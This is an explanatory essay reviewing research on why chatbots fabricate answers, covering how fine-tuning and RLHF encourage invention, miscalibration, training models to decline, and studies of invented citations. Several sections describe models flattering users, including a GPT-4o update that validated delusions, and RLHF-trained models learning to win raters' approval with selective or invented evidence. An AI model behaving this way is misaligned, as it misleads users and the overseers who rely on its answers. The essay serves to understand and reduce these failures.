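Many users do question what they read. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real conversations with chatbots. In about 369,000 of them, the user was replying to something that could be checked, and in 28.7% of those replies the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. The figure is approximate because a language model classified the replies. It also omits users who checked an answer elsewhere without saying so, and includes those who challenged a correct answer.

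The chatbots gave users little help in checking the answers. Nearly a third of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% included a written web address. The saved records may have lost some links that users could see at the time.

People are also more careful when more is at stake. Warren and colleagues' participants rated the medical answers as less accurate than the gardening and physics ones, regardless of label, though the difference was again small, about 0.15 points out of five.

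Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that readers can detect false answers. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, they showed 599 people 18 questions each, with a mix of true answers, false answers and, for most participants, a few refusals. The false answers were plausible ones that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written on request. On a five-point accuracy scale, participants rated the false answers about 0.8 points lower than the true ones, over five times the difference in Warren and colleagues' experiment.

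But the questions came from TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions, and the researchers left out obscure topics and trivia, so many participants probably already knew something about the subjects. The result applies mainly to the top row of the two-by-two table and is weak evidence about invented birthdays.

The participants also rated their satisfaction with each reply, scoring true answers highest, false answers second and refusals lowest. An unexplained refusal scored only about 1.2 out of 5. A short explanation, for example that the system had found conflicting information, raised this to 1.9 when refusals were rare, but made no significant difference when they were more frequent. Refusals neither increased people's trust in the remaining answers nor lowered their overall opinion of the chatbot. Even readers who could see that an answer was less accurate preferred it to none,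 and developers were training their chatbots on human preferences of this kind.

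## How did example answers and human ratings change the behaviour?

Base models could already distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones to some extent, but pretraining did little to teach them to decline when a name was unfamiliar. That had to come from post-training, where developers used supervised fine-tuning on sample answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Both methods made models more useful and, in some tests, more truthful. But they could also teach a model to invent answers, because the people who wrote the samples knew things the model did not, and the people who rated its replies could not check every claim.

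### Copying someone who knows more

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the lead developer of ChatGPT, explained the danger of example answers in a public lecture at Berkeley on 19 April 2023. Berkeley News released the lecture as a podcast, *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*, and The Decoder, an AI news site, reported his argument.

A base model already contains many facts, and fine-tuning teaches it how to use them in answers. Suppose a user in a sample conversation asks for the genre of *Star Wars*, and the answer is "Sci-Fi". The model learned that fact in pretraining, so the sample only teaches it to give an answer it has. In another sample, the user asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the answer is "Solo". The pretraining text never mentioned the film, so the model has no basis for that answer. Training still makes the title more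 probable, which teaches the model to answer such questions with a specific title whether or not it has learned one.

Example answers can also teach a model to withhold facts it has learned, as when a trainer writes "I don't know" under a question the model could have answered. Trainers can't see which facts a model has learned, so they make both this mistake and the opposite one without noticing. OpenAI acknowledged this problem when it launched ChatGPT.

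Gao (2021) made a similar argument in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, before ChatGPT existed. When a model imitates a better-informed person, it has to guess the information it lacks and then act "as confidently as if it had actually observed that info". Gao was especially worried that nothing in the output shows that the model guessed.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, expanded on Schulman's lecture. A model can memorise an unfamiliar question-and-answer pair, which does little harm or good. If it instead generalises from the pair, as trainers want it to do with all other examples, it learns to make things up. Goldberg concluded that developers must use reinforcement learning for questions of fact, because invented answers will usually be wrong and score badly in the long run.

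Both men applied the argument to the open models of early 2023, which small teams had fine-tuned on the output of OpenAI's models. Such a model would copy confident answers about facts it had never learned. It might also decline to answer questions it could have answered, because it was copying ChatGPT.

### Known and unknown facts

The argument was plausible but untested until researchers could tell which facts a model had learned. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked a base version of Google's PaLM 2 questions built from Wikidata entries, each 170 times. They used ten prompts, each with four worked examples, and from each took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. They then sorted the questions into four categories.

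| Category | What the base model did | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Its most probable answer was always right | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Its most probable answer was sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Only some random samples were right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | It was never right | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

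The researchers fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts, and tested it on questions outside the training set. It learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the training set, when the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the Unknown ones. Removing the Unknown facts from the training set hardly changed accuracy at that point.

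When the researchers continued to 50 passes, the model could reproduce every training answer, but its accuracy on the test questions fell, and it fell further when more of the training facts were Unknown. A simple formula described the pattern well, accounting for 86% of the variation in accuracy:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of Known facts that the model has learned to reproduce, and U is the same for Unknown facts. If half of the set is Unknown, the formula predicts a score of 40.6% for a model that learns only the Known half and 36.4% for one that learns everything. The measured scores were 43.0% at the peak and 38.8% after 50 passes. Both were higher than predicted, but the drop was the same, about four points.

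The damage extended to facts the model had known very well. When trained only on Unknown facts, it answered 95.6% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly if training stopped early, but only 55.8% after 50 passes. Errors also increased on seven kinds of question absent from the training set. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make a model worse at naming the founders of companies.

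This is strong evidence against using fine-tuning to add facts, at least for the one model tested, but it doesn't quite test Schulman's claim. The models answered every question, so they went from right answers to wrong ones, not from abstaining to inventing. That could also happen if the new facts interfered with the old. Consistent with this explanation, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that after a model learned new facts, the answers it had learned became more probable even in unrelated contexts. Gekhman and colleagues favour the learned-habit explanation because the errors spread to unrelated kinds of question, though interference could spread as well.

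Training only on the best-known facts gave an overall accuracy of 40.5%, compared with 43.6% for training on MaybeKnown facts. The model apparently benefits from practice at recalling facts it only half remembers.

### The best blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, came closer to Schulman's claim by changing the answers attached to unfamiliar questions. They reasoned that a model can't easily learn the right answer to each unfamiliar question in its training set, but can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. The best it can do without using the question is a blind guess:

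P<sub>unf</sub> = arg min<sub>P</sub> Σ L(P, s<sub>i</sub>)

The sum covers the unfamiliar training examples, s<sub>i</sub> is the target answer (or, in reinforcement learning, the scoring rule) for example i, and L is the training loss. P<sub>unf</sub> is the single spread of answers that gives the lowest total loss when the model uses it for every unfamiliar example. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on P<sub>unf</sub> whenever a question was unfamiliar.

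They first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice exam questions. In one training set, the right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, this was still true for familiar questions, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were split evenly between B and C. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model drifted towards choosing evenly among the four letters and the second towards choosing B or C.

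With trivia questions, the researchers compared three sets of sample answers:

- **Correct answers throughout.** The model gave more and more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
- **"I don't know" for unfamiliar questions.** The model increasingly said "I don't know" as questions became less familiar.
- **The same number of "I don't know" answers, placed at random.** The model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

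Comparing the last two shows that examples of people admitting ignorance taught a model to abstain only if the questions were ones that this particular model could not answer. Supervised fine-tuning on such examples taught abstention by itself, so Goldberg's conclusion that developers must use reinforcement learning was too strong.

The scoring used in reinforcement learning also affected whether models guessed on unfamiliar questions. The researchers gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is 2p − 3(1 − p), or 5p − 3. When "I don't know" also scored −3, guessing was never worse than abstaining, and the models guessed. When "I don't know" scored 0, guessing had a higher expected score than abstaining only if p was above 60%, and the models increasingly abstained on unfamiliar questions.

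The work used a small model and mostly short answers, but it offers a good explanation for a chatbot's polished biography of an obscure botanist. Human trainers who write example answers about obscure people look them up and give full, specific details. These people are unfamiliar to the model, so full, specific answers become its default for anyone unfamiliar. Kang and colleagues also report that if the example answers leave out unfamiliar details, the model writes shorter replies with fewer errors.

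### What happened in InstructGPT

OpenAI released InstructGPT, a close relative of ChatGPT, in January 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its training and is the best early record of both methods. Starting from GPT-3 and with about 40 hired contractors, the researchers fine-tuned the model on sample answers to about 13,000 prompts, trained a reward model on rankings of replies to 33,000 prompts, and used another 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

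The paper's main comparison is between the first model, GPT-3, and the last, InstructGPT. On tasks with a supplied text, such as summarising a document, GPT-3 made up information in 41% of cases and InstructGPT in 21%. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) also gave the result for the intermediate model, which had been fine-tuned but not yet trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's published figures combine models of different sizes.

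| Model | Made up information not in the supplied text | TruthfulQA score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% | 0.224 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 7.8% | 0.206 |
| InstructGPT (after RLHF) | 17.2% | 0.413 |

InstructGPT's rate of invention is 17.2% on the page and 21% in the paper, both at least twice the fine-tuned model's rate. Sample answers had removed most of the invention, and training on human ratings brought some of it back. The pattern was reversed on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, where the sample answers did not help and the ratings nearly doubled the score. According to the paper's acknowledgements, Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the test's creators, pointed out that automatic scoring exaggerated this gain. The paper describes the improvement as small but significant.

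Neither column measures invented answers about obscure subjects. The first measures how often the model departed from a text it was given, and GPT-3's rate may be high partly because it sometimes didn't attempt the task. When OpenAI asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it replied with a list of similar requests, such as one to explain gravity.

Ratings can also teach a model to express doubt. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to reward "epistemic humility", meaning openness about the limits of one's knowledge, and InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions with clear answers. When prompted to reply "I have no comment" if it was unsure, it tended to give truthful but uninformative answers. However, the contractors put helpfulness to the user first when ranking answers for training, and prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation.

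Human preferences also affected how long OpenAI fine-tuned its model. It made 16 passes through the sample answers because people preferred the replies of longer-trained models, even though the model's predictions on unseen samples stopped improving after one pass. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, training on facts the model didn't know was harmless at first but became harmful when training continued for long. The two set-ups differ too much to show that OpenAI's extra passes caused the model to invent answers, but if they did, raters would have had trouble noticing.

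### From honest probabilities to high scores

In its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI reported that another side effect of post-training was worse calibration. On multiple-choice exam questions, the model's expected calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 afterward, about ten times larger. Kalai and Vempala interpreted this as a tradeoff in which post-training reduces the rate of hallucination but worsens calibration.

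The change follows from what each kind of training rewards. Pretraining favours calibration. If option A is right on 60% of many similar questions and option B on 40%, the best predictor gives them those probabilities. Under a scheme that gives one point for each right answer, a model does best by always picking A, which averages 0.6 points. Picking A 60% of the time and B 40% averages 0.52 (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

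Developers normally limit this drift by penalising the model for moving too far from its fine-tuned version. With such a penalty, the ideal result is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e<sup>r(y)/β</sup>

Here π₀(y) is the fine-tuned model's probability of giving reply y, π(y) is the new probability, r(y) is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. If the average rewards are 0.6 and 0.4 and β is 0.25, the probability of A rises from 60% to 77%. A is no more likely to be correct than before, but anyone who reads the model's probabilities as confidence will think it is.

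*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found the same pattern in answers that models wrote freely. The researchers compared three versions of Mistral 7B, an open model. The base version and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated. The version also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, was significantly miscalibrated. This suggests that the preference stage, rather than post-training as a whole, caused the miscalibration, at least in this family of models.

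*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that post-training still damages calibration even when it improves accuracy, because developers optimise what they measure and seldom measure calibration. It also cites evidence that the chat format contributes, since a post-trained model is significantly more confident in an answer presented as its own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

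Worse calibration also makes a model's probabilities a less reliable guide for software that tries to detect guesses.

### What raters reward

A reward model learns only from comparisons. For each pair of replies, training reduces the loss

−log σ(r<sub>w</sub> − r<sub>l</sub>)

where r<sub>w</sub> is the score of the reply that the rater preferred, r<sub>l</sub> is the score of the other, and σ is again the S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Suppose a user asks for Halina Wierzbnik's date of birth, and 70% of raters prefer an invented date to "I don't know". The reward model fits these ratings best if it scores the date 0.85 higher, since σ(0.85) is 0.7. Under the formula above, with β again at 0.25, a model that gave the date 20% of the time and abstained 80% of the time would end up giving the date 88% of the time.

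The 70% figure is made up, but readers in Nahar and colleagues' experiment also preferred false answers to refusals. Raters may also lack the information to check a statement. Schulman said that RLHF relied on human approval, or "what's convincing, what sounds right". *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Schulman, 2023) describes the method as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get.

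A reward model can misjudge answers even when its human ratings are accurate. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether answers were correct. When all the unfamiliar examples in the training set were correct, the reward model learned to score unfamiliar answers highly in general. A chatbot trained with it would be rewarded for inventing claims about obscure subjects. The researchers found that overly high scores did more harm than overly low ones, so they built reward models that avoid overrating unfamiliar content. This made training on biographies and plot summaries more reliable.

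Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked models to write more or less assertively, then compared the errors marked by crowdworkers with those marked by expert annotators. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the text was assertive. They also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes a model's writing more assertive. If both effects hold, training on human ratings makes the next round of ratings less accurate, because raters miss more of the model's factual errors.

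Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. In about 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's published preference data, they found that agreement with the user's stated views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. They then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on replies to users who had stated a misconception. It scored a well-written reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included a helpful explanation, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time.

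*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model trained for approval becomes better at its task or only better at winning approval. People had between three and ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages, or its programs for solving set problems. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people approved more of the models' work, but it was correct no more often. The share of wrong work that they accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 for the programs. On the reading questions, the model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

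The time limits gave the models an advantage, and the models were small, so the effect may be a different size in a commercial chatbot. But the raters who train chatbots work under time pressure too, and ordinary users rarely spend ten minutes checking an answer.

Lambert's *Lecture 9* describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model validate almost anything. When a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", it replied that this was "incredibly powerful". OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later, although its measurements had looked good during training. OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the reward that kept sycophancy in check.

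### Did the ratings create the flattery?

Two studies from October 2026 trace sycophancy through the training of open models and complicate the case against ratings. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families, from base model to final release, on multiple-choice questions. In some trials a claim such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question, and in others the user objected after the model answered.

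Researchers measured how far a user's claim shifted a model's probabilities, as well as whether it changed the model's answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer, A, a probability of 80% and a wrong answer, B, 10%. A's lead, on a logarithmic scale, is ln(80/10), or 2.1. If the user then suggests B and the probabilities become 50% and 40%, the model still answers A, but the lead falls to 0.2. A count of changed answers would miss this shift, and would make a very confident model look independent when it only started with a larger lead.

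By this measure, every base model already moved towards claims in the prompt, and moved more for a professor's claim than for an unreliable person's, so human ratings can't have created that tendency. But when a user simply objected, base models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained version abandoned correct answers more often than its base model, however firmly it had held them. When the objection named another answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as readily as weakly held ones. Yao and colleagues think this suggests that the models were complying with a disagreement, since the objection contained no evidence.

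Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found a different result in 741 checkpoints (saved versions) from 30 lines of models. They wrote the model's first answer themselves, a verdict on a short moral story, and then had the user disagree. Most of the models already gave way before post-training. From base model to final release, the effect of the user's opinion typically changed by 11 percentage points, rising in some models and falling in others.

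The studies' results differ partly because a model may change its own answer to a factual question less readily than a moral verdict that someone else wrote for it. Modern "base" models are also trained on more than raw text. In OLMo-3 7B, an open model, an opposing opinion at first raised the chance of a changed verdict by 24 points more than a neutral remark did. This gap rose to 59 points within 2,000 training steps, when the developers began to mix in data that contained instructions. Huang and Cai conclude that later training usually changes how much a model yields and does not create the tendency.

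Asking "Are you sure?" is a poor test of whether a chatbot invented something, because it may also withdraw a correct answer. Earlier studies cited by Yao and colleagues found that chat models did this in 10–80% of cases, depending on the model and the wording of the challenge.

### Training a model to decline

If a model invents answers because its training examples go beyond what it knows, developers can measure what it knows and write the examples to match. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) did this by asking a model every question in a training set and comparing its answers with the correct ones. It added "I am sure" to the examples the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" to the rest, then fine-tuned the model on the labelled set. The model became better at separating questions it could answer from those it could not, including on tasks it had not been trained on.

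In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used software instead of human raters to judge replies. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model wrote several replies to the same request, such as a request for a biography. The software scored each reply by how many of its claims Wikipedia supported or, in another version, by how confident the model was in the claims. The researchers then used DPO to train the model towards the higher-scoring replies. Compared with Meta's chat version of Llama 2, the best models had a 58% lower rate of factual errors in biographies and a 40% lower rate in answers to medical questions.

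The model wrote both the better and the worse replies, which matters because training on even accurate text from a better-informed writer can make a model less accurate. Gekhman and colleagues cite an experiment that compared fine-tuning a model on its own writing with fine-tuning it on text it had written with the help of retrieved documents. The retrieved documents made the training text more accurate, but the model trained on that text was less accurate when answering from memory, as expected from Schulman's argument.

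Meta applied a similar principle to its widely used Llama 3 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" instead of adding knowledge. Llama 3 writes a factual question about a passage from its pretraining text, then answers the question several times without seeing the passage. Next, it checks each answer against the passage for correctness and judges whether the answer is informative. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 writes a refusal, which becomes the sample answer for that question.

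The table gives a hypothetical example of this procedure, with four answers per question. The passage for Wierzbnik is a learned society's membership list, which we assume gives 1931 as the year she was elected.

| Question | Answers from memory | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| In what year was Albert Einstein born? | 1879, 1879, 1879, 1879 | To answer |
| In what year did the society elect Halina Wierzbnik? | 1928, 1934, 1926, 1947 | To say that it does not know |
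| In what year did the society elect a better-known member, whose year was 1922? | 1922, 1919, 1922, 1924 | No refusal, because some answers are right |

This method teaches the model to refuse questions it gets wrong, and no human has to guess what it knows. After enough examples, it should also decline questions about other people as obscure as Wierzbnik. This kind of training may connect a model's features for known and unknown names to its refusals. But Llama 3 grades its own answers, and the passage it checks them against may be wrong, so Meta added a small set of human-labelled data on sensitive topics where false statements are common.

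The method also reduces the number of correct answers. A model may fail a question several times in the probe but answer it correctly when a user words it differently or lets the model reason first. Gekhman and colleagues measured this reduction for a similar procedure on PaLM 2. Half of the facts in their training set were Unknown, and they replaced the answers for those facts with "I don't know". The shares of all test questions below are calculated from their results.

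| Sample answers for Unknown facts | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, training stopped early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know", training stopped early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| Correct answers, 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know", 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

With early stopping, the error rate fell by 34.6 percentage points and the share of right answers fell by 6.7. The model lost about one right answer for every five wrong ones it avoided. Extending the training no longer reduced the accuracy of the answers the model did give, but 38% of them were still wrong.

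Most people who want a date for a legal filing or a medical record would accept that exchange. Someone rating chatbot replies one at a time might not, because they would notice a needless refusal but not an error the model had avoided. A developer who teaches a model to decline and then trains it on such ratings may therefore undo some of the earlier training.

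## Did the false answers become harder to spot?

If raters prefer a false answer to a refusal, chatbots trained on their ratings should say "I don't know" less often and give wrong answers instead. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found roughly this pattern in 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. The later models got more questions right, but when they failed, they more often gave a plausible wrong answer, and people who checked the answers frequently accepted wrong ones.

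This fits a common view that chatbots' errors have become rarer but more convincing. Those two claims need separate evidence. If the obvious errors disappear, errors become rarer and readers may catch a smaller share of them, even if none of the remaining errors looks more believable than before.

### Fewer evasions, more wrong answers

Ten of the 32 models were OpenAI GPT models, from the smallest GPT-3 to two versions of GPT-4. Ten were Meta's LLaMA models, and twelve were versions of BLOOM. Some of the 32 were base models and others had been through post-training. Nine pairs of LLaMA and BLOOM models differed only in post-training, which helped separate its effect from that of size.

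The models worked on five kinds of task, with 15 different wordings for each.

| Task | Example | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 24427 + 7120 | More digits to carry |
| Anagrams | Make a word from "ngiotuq" | More letters |
| Geography | Name the largest city within 27 km of Toronto | A less well-known city |
| Science | Multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | Human ratings of difficulty |
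| Transforming information | Extract the domain from an email address | Longer texts and more changes |

The researchers sorted replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Suppose an early model gets 20 of 100 questions right, avoids 50 and answers 30 wrongly, while a later one gets 60 right, avoids 5 and answers 35 wrongly. The later model is far more useful, and its error rate is only slightly higher, but wrong answers make up 35 of its 40 failures (88%), compared with 30 of the earlier model's 80 (38%). The researchers call this share "ultracrepidarianism", a word for giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge.

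The share rose considerably in the real models. In the GPT family, avoidance fell sharply between the smallest GPT-3 and text-davinci-003, a 2022 model trained with RLHF. Avoidance rose slightly with GPT-3.5-turbo, then almost disappeared with GPT-4. The change was smaller in the LLaMA family.

"Avoidant", however, covers any output that isn't an answer, including abstentions and irrelevant text from a base model that has not followed the question. Much of the early avoidance was irrelevant text of this kind, so the decline partly reflects models learning to do what users asked. After post-training, a larger share of the remaining avoidant replies admitted a lack of knowledge, though not consistently, and not often enough to make up for the overall fall.

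Human ratings can't be the only cause either, because the share of wrong answers also rose considerably with the amount of training computation among base models, which had received no ratings. A larger base model is more likely to recognise a question and attempt it, whether or not it has learned the answer.

Ideally, a model would avoid more questions as they became harder, but avoidance rarely increased faster than errors did. The geography task comes closest to the early pattern of inventing facts about obscure subjects. Models answered fewer questions correctly about lesser-known cities, and only the last three GPT models showed even a weak tendency to avoid those questions more often.

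The models also got easy questions wrong. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions in any task, after the science scores were corrected for lucky guesses. A user who has seen a chatbot add two 50-digit numbers will hardly expect it to fail at "Add 3913 and 92", which is the researchers' example of an error that catches people out.

### What human checkers missed

In a separate study, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues showed the models' outputs to people, most of them not experts, and asked them to mark each one as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. The dangerous mistake was to mark a wrong answer as correct. People made it rarely enough for the researchers to call the model safe to use only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Both are simple to check, since anyone can redo a short sum or compare two sets of letters.

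People could tell which questions were hard, but they did not reject more of the answers to them, even though the models made more errors on those questions. Co-author Wout Schellaert concluded in the AlphaGalileo press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that "user supervision to correct errors is not the solution".

This is good evidence that people miss many errors, but weaker evidence that the errors became more convincing. The published curves plot people's mistakes against the difficulty of the question, not the age of the model, so they don't show whether a wrong answer from GPT-4 fooled more people than a wrong answer from GPT-3. Wen, Zhong and colleagues came closer to testing this directly. They found that people accepted more wrong work after a model had been through RLHF, but they compared versions of small models rather than successive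 commercial chatbots.

Still, wrong answers had replaced many irrelevant replies, which a user is unlikely to mistake for answers. The average failure therefore became harder to recognise, even if wrong answers were no more persuasive than before.

All 32 models are more than three years old, and the study left out models that use external tools or advanced reasoning techniques. In a companion document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples of similar failures in newer systems, including OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before answering, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These anecdotes show that the failures still occurred in 2024, but not how often they occurred. GPT-4 almost never declined to answer, but some later models, such as Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, learned to decline.

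### References that anyone can look up

Invented references are a convenient test of whether errors became rarer, because a cited work either exists or it doesn't. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), Walters and Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short papers on 42 topics, such as the purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the British economy. In each prompt, they told the model to act as an academic researcher and cite at least five scholarly sources.

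The 84 papers, all written in early April 2023, cited 636 works. Walters and Wilder searched for each one in Google Scholar, library catalogues, publishers' websites and other sources. They counted a work as real if its title and authors matched or nearly matched, even when the journal or date was wrong. Before calling an article invented, they looked through the journal issue it had supposedly appeared in.

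They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references were invented, compared with 18% of GPT-4's. Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had a substantive error, most often in the date or the volume, issue or page numbers. The table shows these results, along with the number of invented works per paper and the bottom two rows, which are calculated from their figures.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
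|---|---|---|
| Works cited per paper | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| Invented works per paper | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Invented, as a share of all references | 55% | 18% |
| Real but with an error, as a share of all references | 20% | 20% |
| Real and without a substantive error | 26% | 62% |

GPT-4 invented references at a third of GPT-3.5's rate, but the number of invented references in a typical paper fell by less than half because GPT-4 cited nearly twice as many works. The share of references that were real but contained an error did not change.

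The improvement was also uneven. GPT-4 invented 18% of the journal articles it cited but 70% of the book chapters. GPT-3.5 also invented 70% of its book chapters, though there were only 33 chapters in total. The topics were broad ones of the kind set for first-year university students, so both models probably did better than they would have on specialised subjects.

The invented references looked much like the real ones. Only 2% of the invented articles named a journal that did not exist, and invented and real references had the same kinds of formatting error. GPT-3.5 attached web links to invented works more often than to real ones (18% against 5%), though one paper it wrote included a warning that its references were samples "not meant to represent actual sources". Walters and Wilder showed that several superficial clues were useless, but they examined only the references and did not test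 whether readers could tell the invented ones from the real ones. Their results therefore don't show that GPT-4's inventions were more convincing than GPT-3.5's.

A lower rate does make invented references harder to find by spot checks. If they are spread evenly, a reader who looks up three random references from GPT-3.5 has a 91% chance of finding at least one that is invented. The chance falls to 45% with GPT-4 and to 3% with a model that invents 1% of its references. Someone who makes the same check on a better model will therefore usually find nothing wrong, even if the remaining inventions look just as real as the old ones did.

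### The same prompts three years later

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) sent Walters and Wilder's prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They report that these models rarely invented references, though some others still did. In a commentary on the study, also titled *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) says the best current models invent no references, or almost none, on this test.

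Queen and Zou checked 50 published findings about language models, including the one from this test, on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding they fitted a trend line across the models and compared the size of the effect in September 2026 with the original. They called a finding "expired" if a fifth or less of the effect remained.

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
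|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | Inventing references, miscounting letters, abandoning correct answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | Hallucinating in niche domains, inventing names of software packages |
| Persists | 8 | Mostly matters of preference and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 | Praising whatever the user prefers |

A finding that models invented 55% of references could count as expired while they still invented 11%, a fifth of the original rate. The verdict is also based on the trend line, which can hide a model that does much worse than the rest. Turner's reading of the results for the newest models is therefore more informative than the "expired" label.

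References in niche domains improved less than those on broad topics, which fits the earlier finding that larger models can only partly make up for thin coverage in the training text. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* gives a similar impression for a specialised medical field. The default version of ChatGPT-5 produced 2,736 references on subjects from the clinical guidelines of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, and it invented 195 of them (7.1%).

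An earlier study on hip fractures found almost the same rate, 7.9%, for the smaller ChatGPT-4o mini. The two studies used different prompts and guidelines, so the similar rates don't rule out improvement in between. But both studies show that the rate of invention was still substantial in one specialised field after invention had become rare on broad topics in the newest models.

### How the request changes the rate

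How often a model invents answers also depends on what the user asks for. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) gave four models 144 academic questions under five sets of instructions. The models answered without looking anything up and produced 17,443 references.

Software compared each reference with the entries in two scholarly databases and calculated a similarity score:

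s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

Here t, a, y and v measure how well the title, authors, year and journal (or other venue) match. A reference counted as existing if it scored at least 0.85, as fabricated if it scored below 0.60, and as unresolved otherwise. The table gives the results for the two commercial models.

| Instructions | Claude Sonnet: existing | Claude Sonnet: fabricated | GPT-4o: existing | GPT-4o: fabricated |
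|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give five references | 38.1% | 15.7% | 23.5% | 28.1% |
| Give five from a set range of years | 11.9% | 34.7% | 1.9% | 45.1% |
| Survey the field with eight references | 47.5% | 16.1% | 20.3% | 30.2% |
| Give five, without claiming access to training documents | 34.9% | 16.5% | 17.5% | 31.7% |
| All three constraints, with eight references | 10.6% | 35.9% | 0.5% | 45.2% |

Requiring a date range reduced the references' accuracy the most. At most 2.6% of any model's references fell outside the required years, but most of the cited works could not be found. A user who checked only whether the references met the requirements would have seen little wrong.

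All the date ranges ended in 2025 and half covered five years or less, so they called for recent papers, which the models had probably learned least about. The drop may therefore be due more to missing knowledge than to the constraint itself. The survey instruction supports this interpretation. It required more references but let the models choose well-known ones, and Claude Sonnet did better with it than with the basic request.

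The fabrication figures are probably too low. When the researchers checked 100 references by hand, they found that 16 of the 35 unresolved ones were invented, and they could confirm only 4 as real. Reassigning the unresolved references in these proportions gives fabrication rates of 33–75%, depending on the model and instructions.

Telling models not to claim access to training documents also made their references harder for software to check, because the models left out more DOIs, the permanent codes that identify published articles. The share of references with a DOI fell most for LLaMA 3.1-8B, by 11.4 percentage points. Without the codes, the software could confirm fewer references and left more unresolved. These results don't measure whether readers also found the references harder to check.

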